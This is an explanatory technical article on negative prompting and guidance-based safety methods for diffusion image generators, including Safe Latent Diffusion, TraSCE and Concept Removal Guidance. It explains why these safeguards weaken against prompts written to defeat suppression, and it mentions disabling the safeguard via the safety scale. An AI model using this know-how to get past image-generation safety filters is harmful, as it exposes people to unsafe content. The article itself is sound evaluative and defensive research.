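The formula applies the negative prompt from the first step, but the prompt's effect on the picture varies greatly during generation. Ban and colleagues studied this with Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 steps per picture. They looked at the network's cross-attention layers, which score how strongly each word of a prompt relates to each part of the picture.

In generating a picture of a woman, the attention for the word "glasses" settled on her head within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but didn't reach the right place until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The researchers attribute the delay to the way guidance works. The network makes the two predictions separately from the same noisy picture, and guidance then subtracts one from the other. The negative prediction doesn't use the words "a woman", so the network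 cannot place the glasses on a face until a face has begun to show in the picture.

To measure the delay across more pictures, Ban and colleagues divided the strength of the negative word's attention by that of the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, here "woman". They averaged the results over ten pairs of prompts, with ten random starts each. For nouns, the ratio began near 1, peaked around step 5 and then fell. They think the negative run starts forming its object somewhere in the middle of the frame in the earliest steps. By the peak, in their view, it follows the picture's layout and acts on the right spot, and once the object fades, there is less for the word to respond to.

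Adjectives behaved differently, with a ratio that started below 1 and levelled off around step 10, because a word such as "rusty" in the negative prompt has nothing to act on until the image contains a coin. Ten pairs of prompts is a small sample, so the step numbers are best read as rough positions within a 30-step run. Attention also shows where a word is active rather than how much it changes the picture.

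### Removal by cancellation

Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt removes an object by cancelling it while it forms. If both runs of the network predict a potted plant in the same corner, the subtraction removes much of what would have become the plant. If the negative run predicts the plant in a different corner, the subtraction removes something else and the plant stays in the image.

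Their examples fit this account. In a successful removal, the negative prompt's attention reached the plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed one, it didn't reach the plant in the lower right corner until step 8. By then the plant was nearly complete, and the negative prompt changed little more than its fine detail. The researchers present this account as a hypothesis, and comparing successes with failures can't rule out that something else both delays the attention and makes some plants harder to remove.

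If the hypothesis is right, a negative prompt used as a safeguard could work on one picture and fail on the next, even when both prompts stay the same, because the random starting noise affects where and when the unwanted object appears.

### A negative prompt that creates its object

Ban and colleagues found that applying a negative prompt only in the first few steps can add the object it names to the picture. They began with a prompt that produced a person without glasses. When they generated the picture again from the same random start, with "glasses" as a negative prompt during the first three steps only, the person wore glasses. They call this effect "reverse activation".

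One explanation uses the idea of an energy landscape, in which pictures that resemble the training data lie in valleys and unlikely pictures lie on hills. A clear sky and a sky with a sharp Eiffel Tower in it are both in valleys. A sky with a faint, blurry outline of a tower is on the ridge between them, since few photographs look like that. Unless the prompt steers generation toward a tower, a half-formed one slides back into plain sky.

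If only the negative prompt mentions a tower, there is no tower to cancel, so the subtraction leaves a tower-shaped dent in the noise where the sky should be. Against a uniform background, that dent is still a tower-shaped pattern. The network treats it as the beginnings of a tower, and the prediction for the ordinary prompt starts to shift towards one. The researchers call this the inducing effect.

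While the negative prompt is active, it opposes that pull and no tower appears. If the program drops the negative prompt after three steps, nothing opposes the pull. According to Ban and colleagues, predictions also have a kind of momentum, so the pull continues through the following steps until the tower appears.

They tested both parts of the explanation. For the inducing effect, they measured how far the ordinary prompt's prediction pointed in the direction of the negative one, with and without the negative prompt. Across five pairs of prompts and ten random starts for each, adding the negative prompt increased this overlap, as they had expected. For momentum, they compared noise predictions at neighbouring steps and found a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% during the first 25 steps.

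The evidence for the inducing effect is more convincing than the evidence for momentum. High similarity between neighbouring predictions is compatible with momentum but would probably occur without it, because the picture changes only slightly from one step to the next and most of its noise stays the same. The researchers give only two examples of reverse activation, which is too few to tell how common it is.

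### When to switch it on

If a negative prompt does little good before it locates the object it names, and can do harm in the meantime, the obvious remedy is to start it later. Ban and colleagues tried different starting points and counted how many consecutive steps of negative prompting it took to remove an object. In one case, removal took about ten steps when negative prompting started at step 1, but only about four when it started at step 6. After step 11, negative prompting no longer removed the object, presumably because the object's shape was already fixed.

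The researchers settled on steps 5 to 15 and compared using the negative prompt only in this window with using it at every step. They tested 1,000 captions from each of six datasets, with five random starts per caption. GPT-4V named the objects in each picture, and they generated the picture again with one of those objects in the negative prompt.

| Judge | Removed, all 30 steps | Removed, steps 5–15 only | Windowed picture judged closer to the original |
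|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63% | 54% | 83% |
| People | 80% | 65% | 88% |

The paper's caption has the first two columns the other way round, which would make the window better on every measure but conflicts with the paper's other statements. The researchers report that the windowed success rate was about 85% of the full one, as judged by GPT-4V, which is possible only if the window removed fewer objects. They also describe the loss as a small sacrifice for keeping the rest of the picture intact.

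Someone tidying up a holiday scene may well accept that trade-off. An operator trying to keep gore out of images has less reason to, because a failed removal is worse than an altered background. On these figures, applying the negative prompt throughout generation is the better choice for safety, even though it affects the composition somewhat. Applying it only briefly at the start, for instance to save computing, is clearly a bad choice because it risks adding the thing the prompt names. Safe Latent Diffusion, a safety method built on negative guidance, lets the operator set the step at which guidance starts.

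Golan and colleagues found indirect support for timing negative words to the developing picture. They wanted more original images, such as "a new type of pet" that wasn't a cat with wings. At each step, a vision-language model identified what was in the unfinished picture, and the program added the answer, say "cat", to the negative prompt. Applying the completed list from the start produced less creative pictures than letting the list grow during generation. Their main generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5, which predicts a direction of change rather than noise but uses the same replacement formula. They measured novelty rather than removal, so the result is little help in estimating how much unwanted content would get through.

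### Why not just write "no blood"?

A user could also put the prohibition in the ordinary prompt, as in "a knight cleaning his sword, no blood". The word "blood" then goes through the text encoder with the rest of the prompt and affects the prediction that guidance exaggerates. Unless the model has learned how "no" changes the next word, the pull towards blood may increase. In the toy model, if adding "no blood" moved a prompt from (1, 0) to (1, 0.3), guidance would turn the 0.3 into 2.25. With a negative prompt, the model doesn't have to understand negation because the minus sign is in the formula, so users type "blood" there instead of "no blood".

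Guo and Du report that the prompt "a scientist who is not wearing glasses" often produces a scientist with glasses, sometimes more often than "a scientist" does. They compared written negation with negative prompts on 200 deliberately difficult requests, such as a bicycle without wheels. The open model Qwen-Image left out the unwanted part in 10% of pictures when the prompt prohibited it and in 19% when a negative prompt named it.

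Both figures are low, and 19% may be little better than chance. A different model with no negative guidance left the part out 19.5% of the time, partly because some prompts hinted at its absence with words such as "empty". Ordinary negative prompting with a 28-step model reached 30%. Guo and Du's method, which reverses the sign of the negative words inside the attention layers instead of subtracting finished predictions, reached 54.5% at its strongest setting. GPT-4o, which takes instructions in ordinary language, did best, at 70.5%. An operator would probably see higher rates with incidental content, because removing a bloodstain from a sword is easier than removing the wheels from a bicycle.

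Larger benchmarks confirm that written negation is unreliable. *NegT2IBench* (2026) evaluated 211,200 pictures that eleven models generated from 4,800 prompts. Of the individual statements that the pictures got wrong, 41.5% were prohibitions, meaning the picture showed something the prompt had ruled out. Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder trained to handle negation raised its accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%, so the encoder is probably not the only obstacle.

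In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) compared prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with matching prompts that had no negation. On their measure of how much the negation changes the picture, open models scored below 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, whose makers have since released newer image models, reached about 0.09. The unwanted object usually persisted, but negation hardly ever had the opposite of its intended effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and Du's result with the scientist's glasses, because they compared their prompt with one that didn't mention glasses at all.

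## How was negative prompting turned into a safety setting?

An operator could apply one negative prompt to every request. Schramowski and colleagues object that this would take the negative prompt away from users, who need it for their own purposes, and would considerably change every picture, including the harmless ones. Their alternative, Safe Latent Diffusion, uses a separate safety text and pushes the picture away from it only at some positions. The method needs no further training.

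### A third noise prediction

The safety text is the researchers' list of twenty terms, from "hate" to "cruelty", which they modelled on the content policies of services such as DALL·E. At each step the network makes three noise predictions: one with an empty prompt, one with the user's prompt and one with the safety text. The program combines them as

guided = unconditional + s × (prompt − unconditional − safety)

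safety = strength × (unsafe − unconditional)

Here "unsafe" is the prediction for the safety text. With a strength of 0, this is ordinary guidance. With a strength of 1 everywhere, two unconditional terms cancel and leave

guided = unconditional + s × (prompt − unsafe)

which is the June 2022 rule for combining a wanted concept with an unwanted one. Safe Latent Diffusion differs from that rule because it calculates a separate strength for each of the thousands of numbers in the prediction.

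Users can still supply their own negative prompt. In the code that MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documents, this prompt replaces the empty prompt, and the safety text stays separate. An operator can edit the safety text, but the code cuts off anything beyond the text encoder's length limit without warning. The twenty terms probably use more than half of that limit, so an operator who keeps adding terms will eventually add some that have no effect.

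### Where the safety term applies

The strength at each position depends on the difference between the prompt's prediction and the unsafe one:

strength = min(1, k × |prompt − unsafe|) where prompt − unsafe is below a threshold, and 0 elsewhere

The number k is the safety scale. The method is meant to leave a position unchanged when the prompt's prediction is clearly higher than the unsafe one, and otherwise to push away from the unsafe prediction.

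The table shows the result at four made-up positions, with an unconditional prediction of 0 and a guidance scale of 7.5. The medium setting has k = 1,000 and a threshold of 0.01, and the maximum setting has k = 5,000 and a threshold of 1.

| Position | Prompt | Unsafe | Ordinary guidance | Medium | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
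| C | 0.0600 | 0.0595 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| D | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.30 |

At position A, the difference is −0.04, which is below the threshold. Its size times 1,000 is 40, which is capped at 1. The guided value is therefore 7.5 × (0.02 − 0.06) = −0.30. At position B, the difference is above the threshold, so the medium setting changes nothing.

The strength falls between 0 and 1 only at position C. In the medium setting, any difference larger than 0.001 reaches the cap, so the strength works almost like an on/off switch.

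Position D is position A with the signs reversed. In both, the safety text pulls in the same direction as the prompt, but more strongly. The medium setting corrects A but not D because its threshold applies to the signed difference, even though the sign of a noise value has nothing to do with safety. The maximum setting corrects both because nearly every position passes its threshold, but it also changes B.

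*SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) also points out that the strength increases as the two predictions move apart, although the push should be strongest where the prompt most resembles the unsafe text. If the predictions are identical, the strength is 0. The cap limits this problem to positions where the predictions nearly coincide, but those may be common when a prompt closely matches the safety text.

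### A misprint in the formula

The equation in the paper has "max" where the formula above has "min", and so do the conference version and the pseudo-code in the appendix. But the researchers describe clipping the strength to avoid visible artifacts, and they explain that a very large k does no harm because it only brings more values to 1, which is true only with "min". With "max", the strength at position A would be 40 and the guided value would be −17.85, while the researchers want predictions to stay between −1 and 1.

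The working code settles the question. MindSpore Lab's version limits the strength to a maximum of 1, and Yu and Moon also write the formula with "min". The pseudo-code can't be relied on here because it also leaves out a plus sign and the unconditional term at the start of the guidance formula. Anyone who programs the method from the printed equation will get something quite different from what the researchers describe.

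### Warm-up and momentum

Two additions control when the safety term acts and how it builds up. During a warm-up period, the program calculates the safety term but doesn't subtract it. A longer warm-up preserves the image's composition and limits changes to finer details. Schramowski and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 warm-up steps out of about 50, and never more than half.

Momentum strengthens a push that continues in the same direction from step to step. It uses a running average of past safety terms:

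safety = strength × (unsafe − unconditional) + m × average

new average = b × average + (1 − b) × safety

The number m sets how much the average adds, and b sets how slowly the average changes. The average starts at zero and builds up during the warm-up, which helps with unsafe content that fills much of the picture and takes shape before the safety term starts to act.

Because of momentum, the cap of 1 also doesn't limit the total push. If the first part of the safety term stayed the same at every step, the total would approach that part divided by (1 − m), or twice that part when m = 0.5. In the strong setting, which has seven warm-up steps, the total would already be about 1.7 times that part when the program starts applying it. The researchers found that values of m above 0.5 can cause significant artifacts.

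### Four settings

Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings for different kinds of users.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | k | Threshold | m | b | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | removes superficial blood splatters; may leave nudity in an oil painting |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | may put a nude figure in a bikini |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | adds more clothing, such as a dress |
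| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | acts from the first step and often changes the picture as much as a plain negative prompt |

The maximum setting is outside the ranges the researchers recommend for warm-up, k and threshold. The safety term acts at almost every position from the start, so the method loses most of what distinguishes it from a negative prompt. The researchers still suggest this setting for sensitive uses, such as services for children, together with a check of the finished picture.

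Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the manual page for the method in a widely used software library, lists medium as the default setting. The company now marks its implementation of the method as deprecated, so people can still use it but the company no longer tests it.

### Results on I2P

The researchers tested every setting on I2P the same way as the unprotected model, generating ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A picture counted as inappropriate if it was flagged by Q16 or by NudeNet, a nudity detector used only to find exposed genitalia. For comparison, they also used the safety text as a plain negative prompt.

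| Content | No safeguard | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven categories | 39% | 18% | 29% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Sexual | 35% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Hate | 40% | 18% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Shocking | 52% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 13% |

Schramowski and colleagues' method worked better than a plain negative prompt only at its strong and maximum settings, although they conclude that negative prompting works less well. The negative prompt did much better than the weak setting and about as well as medium, the default. An operator who chooses medium over a negative prompt therefore gets no extra safety, but the pictures should stay closer to what they would have been, and users can still write their own negative prompts.

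The remaining 9% may be mostly false alarms, since it roughly equals the researchers' estimate of the detectors' false alarm rate. Correcting for false alarms lowers the share of unsafe pictures without a safeguard from 39% to about 33%. The same correction would leave 10% with the negative prompt, 11% with the medium setting, 4% with strong and none with maximum. The strong setting would then prevent 87% of the unsafe pictures, compared with 67% on the raw figures.

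The estimate of the false alarm rate is partly circular, because it assumes that the maximum setting removed nearly all unsafe content. The paper doesn't include a human count to support it. Yu and Moon show examples that are still unsafe at the maximum setting, so at least some of the flagged pictures are probably real failures. They blame the cap, which limits the push even for very unsafe prompts, and the threshold, which spreads the push over parts of the picture that have little to do with the unsafe content. The model can then produce a different picture that is just as unsafe.

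A system with a low average rate of unsafe pictures may still produce several in a row for someone who happens on a bad prompt. Schramowski and colleagues estimated the share of pictures that detectors would flag for the worst prompt if a user tried 25 I2P prompts, with ten pictures each. Without a safeguard, the share was 96%. The strong setting reduced it to 72% and the maximum setting to 60%. False alarms inflate these figures more than the averages, because choosing the worst prompt tends to select one on which the detectors make many mistakes. With 200 prompts about shocking content, the figure reached almost 100% even at the maximum setting.

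### Effects on ordinary pictures

The researchers measured picture quality by generating pictures from ordinary captions and calculating their FID, where a lower score is better. They also had people compare pictures made with and without the safeguard.

| Setting | FID | Quality judged better or equal | Match to prompt judged better or equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 14.43 | – | – |
| Weak | 15.81 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
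| Medium | 16.90 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| Strong | 18.28 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Maximum | 18.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

FID rose by 30% between no safeguard and the maximum setting, while an automatic measure of how well pictures matched their captions hardly changed. Yu and Moon later measured a much larger increase in FID, from 19.36 to 33.85.

Schramowski and colleagues argue that FID doesn't necessarily reflect what people like, and that users even slightly preferred the pictures made with the safeguard. They measured this preference using DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts, and made ten pictures per prompt. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each pair of pictures and could choose either one or say they had no preference.

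The percentages in the table include indifferent answers, which makes them look more favourable than they are. At the maximum setting, workers preferred the original in 36.4% of the quality comparisons. If 27.2% of the answers were indifferent, workers would have preferred the safe version just as often. The table alone therefore can't show that people liked the safe pictures better.

The supplement adds better evidence. Schramowski and colleagues found that workers moved from indifference towards preferring the safe pictures as the safeguard became stronger. They suspect that those pictures were more cheerful, and mention happy pets. If so, the safeguard was changing the mood of harmless pictures. People comparing two pictures of a dog may well prefer the happier dog, but someone illustrating a story about a lost dog would not. The shift towards the safe version was much smaller when workers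 judged which picture better matched the prompt.

### Fifty nationalities

The researchers also repeated their test of prompts containing a nationality and the word "body", using the strong setting. The average share of nude pictures across 50 countries fell from 35% to 9.25%. For Japan, it fell from over 75% to 12.0%.

Japan was no longer far above the rest, but countries whose prompts had produced the most nudity without the safeguard still tended to produce more with it. The rank correlation between countries' shares with and without the safeguard was 0.52, where 1 would mean that the countries stayed in the same order and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

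One would expect this from a safety text that mentions nudity but not nationality. It suppresses nude pictures without removing the association that makes them more likely for some countries. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for the 50 countries. Schramowski and colleagues accept that their method can't replace better data, and that people can only counteract a bias they have noticed.

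Stable Diffusion 2.0 allows a rough comparison with filtering the data, since its developers had removed much of the sexual content before training.

| Test | Version 1.4 | 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion | Version 2.0 | 2.0 with Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality and "body" | 36% | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| I2P, sexual content | 35% | 6% | 29% | 5% |
| I2P, all categories | 39% | 9% | 40% | 10% |

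Filtering cut nudity in the nationality test by two thirds but barely changed the results on I2P as a whole, most of which isn't about sex. The researchers report that combining filtering with safety guidance worked best, which was true for nudity, but across all of I2P the combination was no better than Safe Latent Diffusion on the older model. The two models also have different text encoders, so filtering may not explain every difference between them.

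### A safeguard that depends on unsafe training data

Safe Latent Diffusion works only if the model has learned what its safety text describes. A model trained without images of blood would make much the same noise prediction for "blood" as for a meaningless word, and pushing away from that prediction would not remove blood. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all potentially inappropriate content from training data. In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to other image generators and suggest that a model that reflects "the world's ugliness" can be valuable.

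A model that has never learned to depict blood has less need of a safeguard against it. The argument is therefore most persuasive for partial filtering, which might leave a model able to produce something unsafe but less able to recognise it in text. There is little sign of this in the results for Stable Diffusion 2.0, where Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the rate of sexual images from 29% to 5%, about as large a cut as on the unfiltered model. More thorough filtering might have a different effect, and the researchers present their concern as a reasonable assumption rather than a finding.

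The advice to keep such content also suits only a model that stays on its operator's computers, because anyone who downloads the model can switch the safeguard off. In Hugging Face's software, setting the safety scale below 1 is enough to do this. Even for a hosted service, the advice can't justify keeping illegal images.

### Reversal and censorship

Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse the direction of the safety term to make a generator produce mainly inappropriate pictures. This adds little danger to an openly released model, because anyone who can alter its guidance can also remove its safeguards and prompt for such pictures directly.

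They also recognise that similar techniques could censor image generators, and this risk seems more serious. The method steers images away from whatever the safety text names. A government could require a service to add "protest" or "police violence" to that text. A user who asked for a crowd outside a parliament might then get an image of tourists and never learn why, as with silent rewriting.

A safety text can impose one group's views even when its writer has no bad intentions. The researchers note that what a model treats as inappropriate may reflect the social groups represented in its training data. The model learned the meaning of "obscene" in the safety text from English captions on the web, so the operator can't look up the definition it uses.

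The researchers urge everyone who uses the method to state which content it suppresses. Hugging Face's version of the software makes this easy by returning the active safety text with every picture. But the text goes to the program that requested the picture, and that program's operator decides whether users see it.

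## Why does fixed negative guidance fail, and does adaptive guidance do better?

A negative prompt with a fixed weight distorts pictures that contain nothing unwanted, as the teapot in the two-coordinate example showed. Its push also weakens when the prompt describes the unwanted content, which is when an operator needs it.

### A push that shrinks to nothing

The weakening follows from the standard rule:

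guided = negative + s × (prompt − negative)

Subtracting the negative prediction from both sides and taking lengths gives

|guided − negative| = s × |prompt − negative|

The left side is the distance that the rule puts between the picture and the unwanted content. It shrinks in proportion to the gap between the two predictions. If the predictions coincide, the distance is zero, which is the guidance collapse described earlier. Jain and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the prompt and the negative prompt share no words, as long as their predictions are alike.

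Suppose a prompt written to defeat suppression has the prediction (0.1, 0.95) in the toy model, with hardly any subject and nearly as much blood as the word "blood" itself. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the standard rule gives

(0, 1) + 7.5 × (0.1, −0.05) = (0.75, 0.625)

The result still pulls the picture towards blood, and more strongly than the battlefield prompt did (0.25).

Real predictions show the same tendency. Jain and colleagues measured the gap at each step and found it was below 1.0 in 39% of cases for prompts written to defeat suppression, compared with 10% for harmless prompts. The predictions came close but rarely coincided, so the collapse is usually partial.

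Although the push is proportional to s, raising the guidance scale from 7.5 to 20 increased the average attack success rate on three sets of 95 hostile prompts from 27% to 50%, and worsened FID from 18.33 to 25.33. Collapse alone can't explain this, because a scale of 20 would reduce the toy prompt's blood coordinate to 0. But a prompt can also point at blood more strongly than the word "blood" does. For a prompt at (0.1, 1.05), the difference has the wrong sign, so the blood coordinate rises from 1.375 at a scale of 7.5 to 2.0 at a scale of 20. The researchers give a similar explanation, that a higher scale amplifies whatever pull the hostile prompt has left.

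### Falling back to the empty prompt

Their remedy, TraSCE (short for "trajectory steering for concept suppression"), makes two changes. The first is to start from the unconditional prediction instead of the negative one:

guided = unconditional + s × (prompt − negative)

This is the June 2022 rule for combining concepts, now used because of how it behaves when the two predictions coincide. In that case, the program draws whatever the model produces for an empty prompt. The toy prompt at (0.1, 0.95) now gives (0.75, −0.375), a slight push away from blood. Falling back on the empty prompt is only as safe as the model's typical picture, but it is better than drawing the forbidden thing.

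The new starting point doesn't fully deal with the prompt at (0.1, 1.05), which still gets a blood coordinate of 0.375. TraSCE therefore adds a steering step. After making the three predictions, the program measures the gap between the prompt's prediction and the negative one and calculates a weight:

weight = exp(−gap² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, the weight is 0.88 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.01 for a gap of 3. The program then slightly alters the unfinished picture, in proportion to this weight, to make the two predictions more alike. With the new starting point, if they become identical, the hostile prompt cancels out and only the empty one remains. This step hardly affects prompts with a large gap.

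The table gives the average attack success rate on the three sets of 95 prompts, with nudity as the unwanted content.

| Starting point | Steering | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 88.8% | 16.71 |
| Negative prediction | no | 27.0% | 18.33 |
| Negative prediction | yes | 11.7% | 18.45 |
| Unconditional prediction | no | 8.8% | 18.59 |
| Unconditional prediction | yes | 1.8% | 17.41 |

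Both changes help, but the third row doesn't fit the explanation. With the standard rule, making the predictions more alike should move the picture towards the negative prompt, yet steering cut successful attacks by more than half. Steering must therefore do something besides trigger a harmless collapse.

TraSCE did less well on a set of 1,000 hostile prompts, where 16.6% still succeeded, compared with 44.4% for a plain negative prompt. For violence the figures were 50.0% and 94.8%, though Jain and colleagues treat these as only indicative because violence is hard to define and detect. Pictures from hostile prompts can come out incoherent, but this hardly matters if the prompt was mostly nonsense. The steering step slows generation from 5.5 seconds to 14.3, because the program has to work backwards through the network to find out how to alter the picture.

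### Damage to objects nobody named

TraSCE fixes the weakness against hostile prompts but still distorts harmless ones. In the toy model, its new starting point moves the teapot even further from blood, from −6.5 to −7.5.

Jain and colleagues measured this kind of damage with ten objects, including churches, golf balls and chain saws. They suppressed one object at a time, prompted the model for all ten, and used an image classifier to identify the results. TraSCE reduced the share of pictures in which the classifier recognised the suppressed object from 78.2% to 0.06%, but accuracy on the nine other objects also fell, from 78.2% to 55.8%.

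A plain negative prompt did nearly as much damage, lowering accuracy on the other objects to 56.9%, and it left the suppressed object recognisable in 19.4% of pictures. Most of the harm therefore comes from negative prompting itself rather than from TraSCE's additions. Two methods that edit the model's weights and use a list of things to preserve kept accuracy on the other objects at about 79%. The classifier has biases (it tends to label aerial scenes as parachutes), but these affect every method in the comparison.

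The small changes in FID did not indicate damage this large. That test suppressed nudity rather than objects, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a good FID for one banned concept doesn't show that other bans are harmless.

### A weight that follows a probability

To avoid altering harmless pictures, a safeguard has to apply weaker guidance when there is less to remove. Dynamic Negative Guidance, which Koulischer and colleagues published in 2025, sets the guidance weight at each step from the estimated probability that the picture will contain the unwanted content. Choi and colleagues explain how the method works.

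The method corrects the weak point in the June 2022 derivation, which divided by the probability that a picture shows blood. Dynamic Negative Guidance multiplies by 1 − p instead, the probability that it doesn't. The slope of the logarithm of 1 − p equals −p / (1 − p) times the slope of the logarithm of p, so the weight becomes

weight = λ × p / (1 − p)

With λ = 1, a probability of 1% gives a weight of about 0.01, which barely changes the teapot, while 50% gives a weight of 1 and 90% gives 9. To estimate p, the program starts from a fixed guess, such as 10%, and updates it at every step by comparing how well the picture's path so far fits the prompt with and without the unwanted content.

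When p is close to 1, small errors in it change the weight a lot. Raising the estimate from 98% to 99% raises the weight from 49 to 99, so practical versions cap the weight. Choi and colleagues more often saw the opposite problem, with the estimate rarely coming close to 1, which they attribute to the vagueness of concepts described in ordinary language. "Not nudity" covers nearly every picture, so the model has no single alternative to compare with. With a mild setting, 51.7% of 151 hostile prompts succeeded. A setting that sharpens the estimate reduced this to 12.6%, but it also lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 31.27 to 30.53. These figures come from the researchers' own modified version of a rival method, so its developers might have got better results.

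### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues proposed Concept Removal Guidance in 2026. It replaces the probability with a score for the presence of the unwanted concept. In its simplest form, for a single step, the score is

presence = |prompt − unconditional|² − |prompt − negative|²

The score is positive when the prompt's prediction is closer to the negative prediction than to the empty one. If it is no higher than a threshold, the program leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold:

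corrected = prompt − weight × (negative − unconditional)

weight = (presence − threshold) / (2 × |negative − unconditional|²)

The program can calculate this weight directly because the score changes linearly with the prediction. In practice, the researchers multiply the weight by 1.8, which works better against hostile prompts. The table shows this method applied to the toy model, with a threshold of 0 and no ordinary guidance.

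| Prompt | Its prediction | Presence | Weight × 1.8 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teapot | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| knight cleaning his sword | (1, 0.4) | −0.2 | 0 | (1, 0.4) |
| bloody battlefield | (1, 0.9) | 0.8 | 0.72 | (1, 0.18) |
| written to defeat suppression | (0.1, 0.95) | 0.9 | 0.81 | (0.1, 0.14) |

The teapot now stays where it was. The blood also stays on the knight's sword, so an operator who wanted to remove it would need a lower threshold.

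The full method combines evidence from earlier steps with a look ahead, in which the program roughly estimates the finished picture from the unfinished one and checks that estimate for the unwanted concept too. Giving the look-ahead too little weight raised the success rate on the 1,000 hostile prompts from 16.4% to 39.0%.

Choi and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, again with nudity as the target. FID in this table measures how much the images generated from 1,000 harmless captions differ from the unprotected model's images, so the values can't be compared with the FID figures for TraSCE above.

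| Method | 151 hostile prompts | 142 hostile prompts | 1,000 hostile prompts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 | – |
| Plain negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.74 |
| TraSCE | 29.1% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 30.67 | 57.11 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 30.79 | 55.97 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.05 |

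Concept Removal Guidance blocked most attacks while changing harmless pictures the least. It took 4.8 seconds per picture instead of 3.2, as expected from running the network three times per step instead of twice. In a test on artistic style, 30 people tried to name the artist each picture imitated. When the prompt requested Van Gogh's style, they recognised him in 84% of the unprotected pictures, 38% of those made with a plain negative prompt and 26% of those made with Concept Removal Guidance. They recognised four other artists about as often as before.

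The results for nudity deserve somewhat less weight because the researchers chose the words of their negative prompt by checking which terms fitted pictures made from the 151-prompt and 1,000-prompt sets, and then tested on the same sets. When they instead used eight words suggested by Grok, a chatbot, the success rate rose from 2.6% to 5.3% on the smaller set and from 16.4% to 27.1% on the larger one. Those rates are still far lower than with the plain negative prompt, but Dynamic Negative Guidance did better on the larger set with the same eight words, at 22.9%.

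The advantage in picture quality also depends on the model. On the newer Stable Diffusion XL, FID was 44.77 with Concept Removal Guidance and 44.81 with a plain negative prompt, and on Stable Diffusion 3 it was 35.46 and 35.83. Attacks still succeeded much less often with Concept Removal Guidance. The threshold was 30 for the oldest model, 75 for XL and 0 for version 3, so an operator can't copy a setting between models.

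TraSCE's results differ greatly between the two papers. Its developers measured success rates of 4.0%, 0.7% and 16.6% on the three sets, while Choi and colleagues measured 29.1%, 13.4% and 49.0%. Choi's team required the detector to be more confident before calling a picture unsafe, which should have lowered the rates, so the detector's threshold can't explain the difference. Part of it probably comes from the sampler, the procedure that turns noise predictions into denoising steps. With another sampler, Choi's team measured 13.9% on the first set and 4.2% on the second, but 55.4% on the third. Each team's method did best in its own tests, and I would want a third party to compare them before trusting the exact ranking.

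An operator usually needs to suppress more than one concept. Concept Removal Guidance can correct for two concepts in turn, but the second requires another run of the network per step. Suppressing violence along with nudity raised the time to 6.4 seconds and FID from 36.05 to 43.15, and between 22% and 26% of the hostile prompts for violence still succeeded. A policy with nine categories would require seven more runs per step than two concepts do, unless the operator combined several categories in one negative prompt.

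### Why a plain negative prompt beats Safe Latent Diffusion

Both papers also tested Safe Latent Diffusion, which applies a safety text only at some positions. For nudity, the plain negative prompt usually worked better. On the 151-prompt set, Jain and colleagues measured a success rate (lower is better) of 24.0% for the negative prompt and 35.8% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting. Choi and colleagues found 33.8% and 78.8%. But in the original tests by Schramowski and colleagues, the maximum setting cut inappropriate pictures to 9% and the negative prompt only to 18%.

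One difference is that the original tests used I2P, whose prompts come from ordinary users, while most of the later ones used prompts written to defeat suppression. Safe Latent Diffusion is weak against these because its strength at each position falls to zero as the prompt's prediction approaches the unsafe one. Only ordinary guidance is then left, and it steers the picture toward the prompt at full strength. But prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Jain and colleagues also tested nudity on I2P and the negative prompt still did better, with 0.74% of pictures flagged compared with 1.74% for Safe Latent Diffusion.

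The detectors also differ. Schramowski and colleagues combined a broad classifier for inappropriate content with a nudity detector that counted only exposed genitalia. Later nudity tests left out the broad classifier and also counted bare breasts, and in some cases buttocks and men's chests, so a topless figure could pass the original nudity check but fail a later one.

The wording of the lists is probably the most important difference. In the original comparison, both methods used the same list of twenty terms, only a few of which concern nudity. Jain and colleagues gave the plain negative prompt a list of nudity terms such as "naked" and "topless". If Safe Latent Diffusion kept its original list, it was also steering images away from theft and vandalism.

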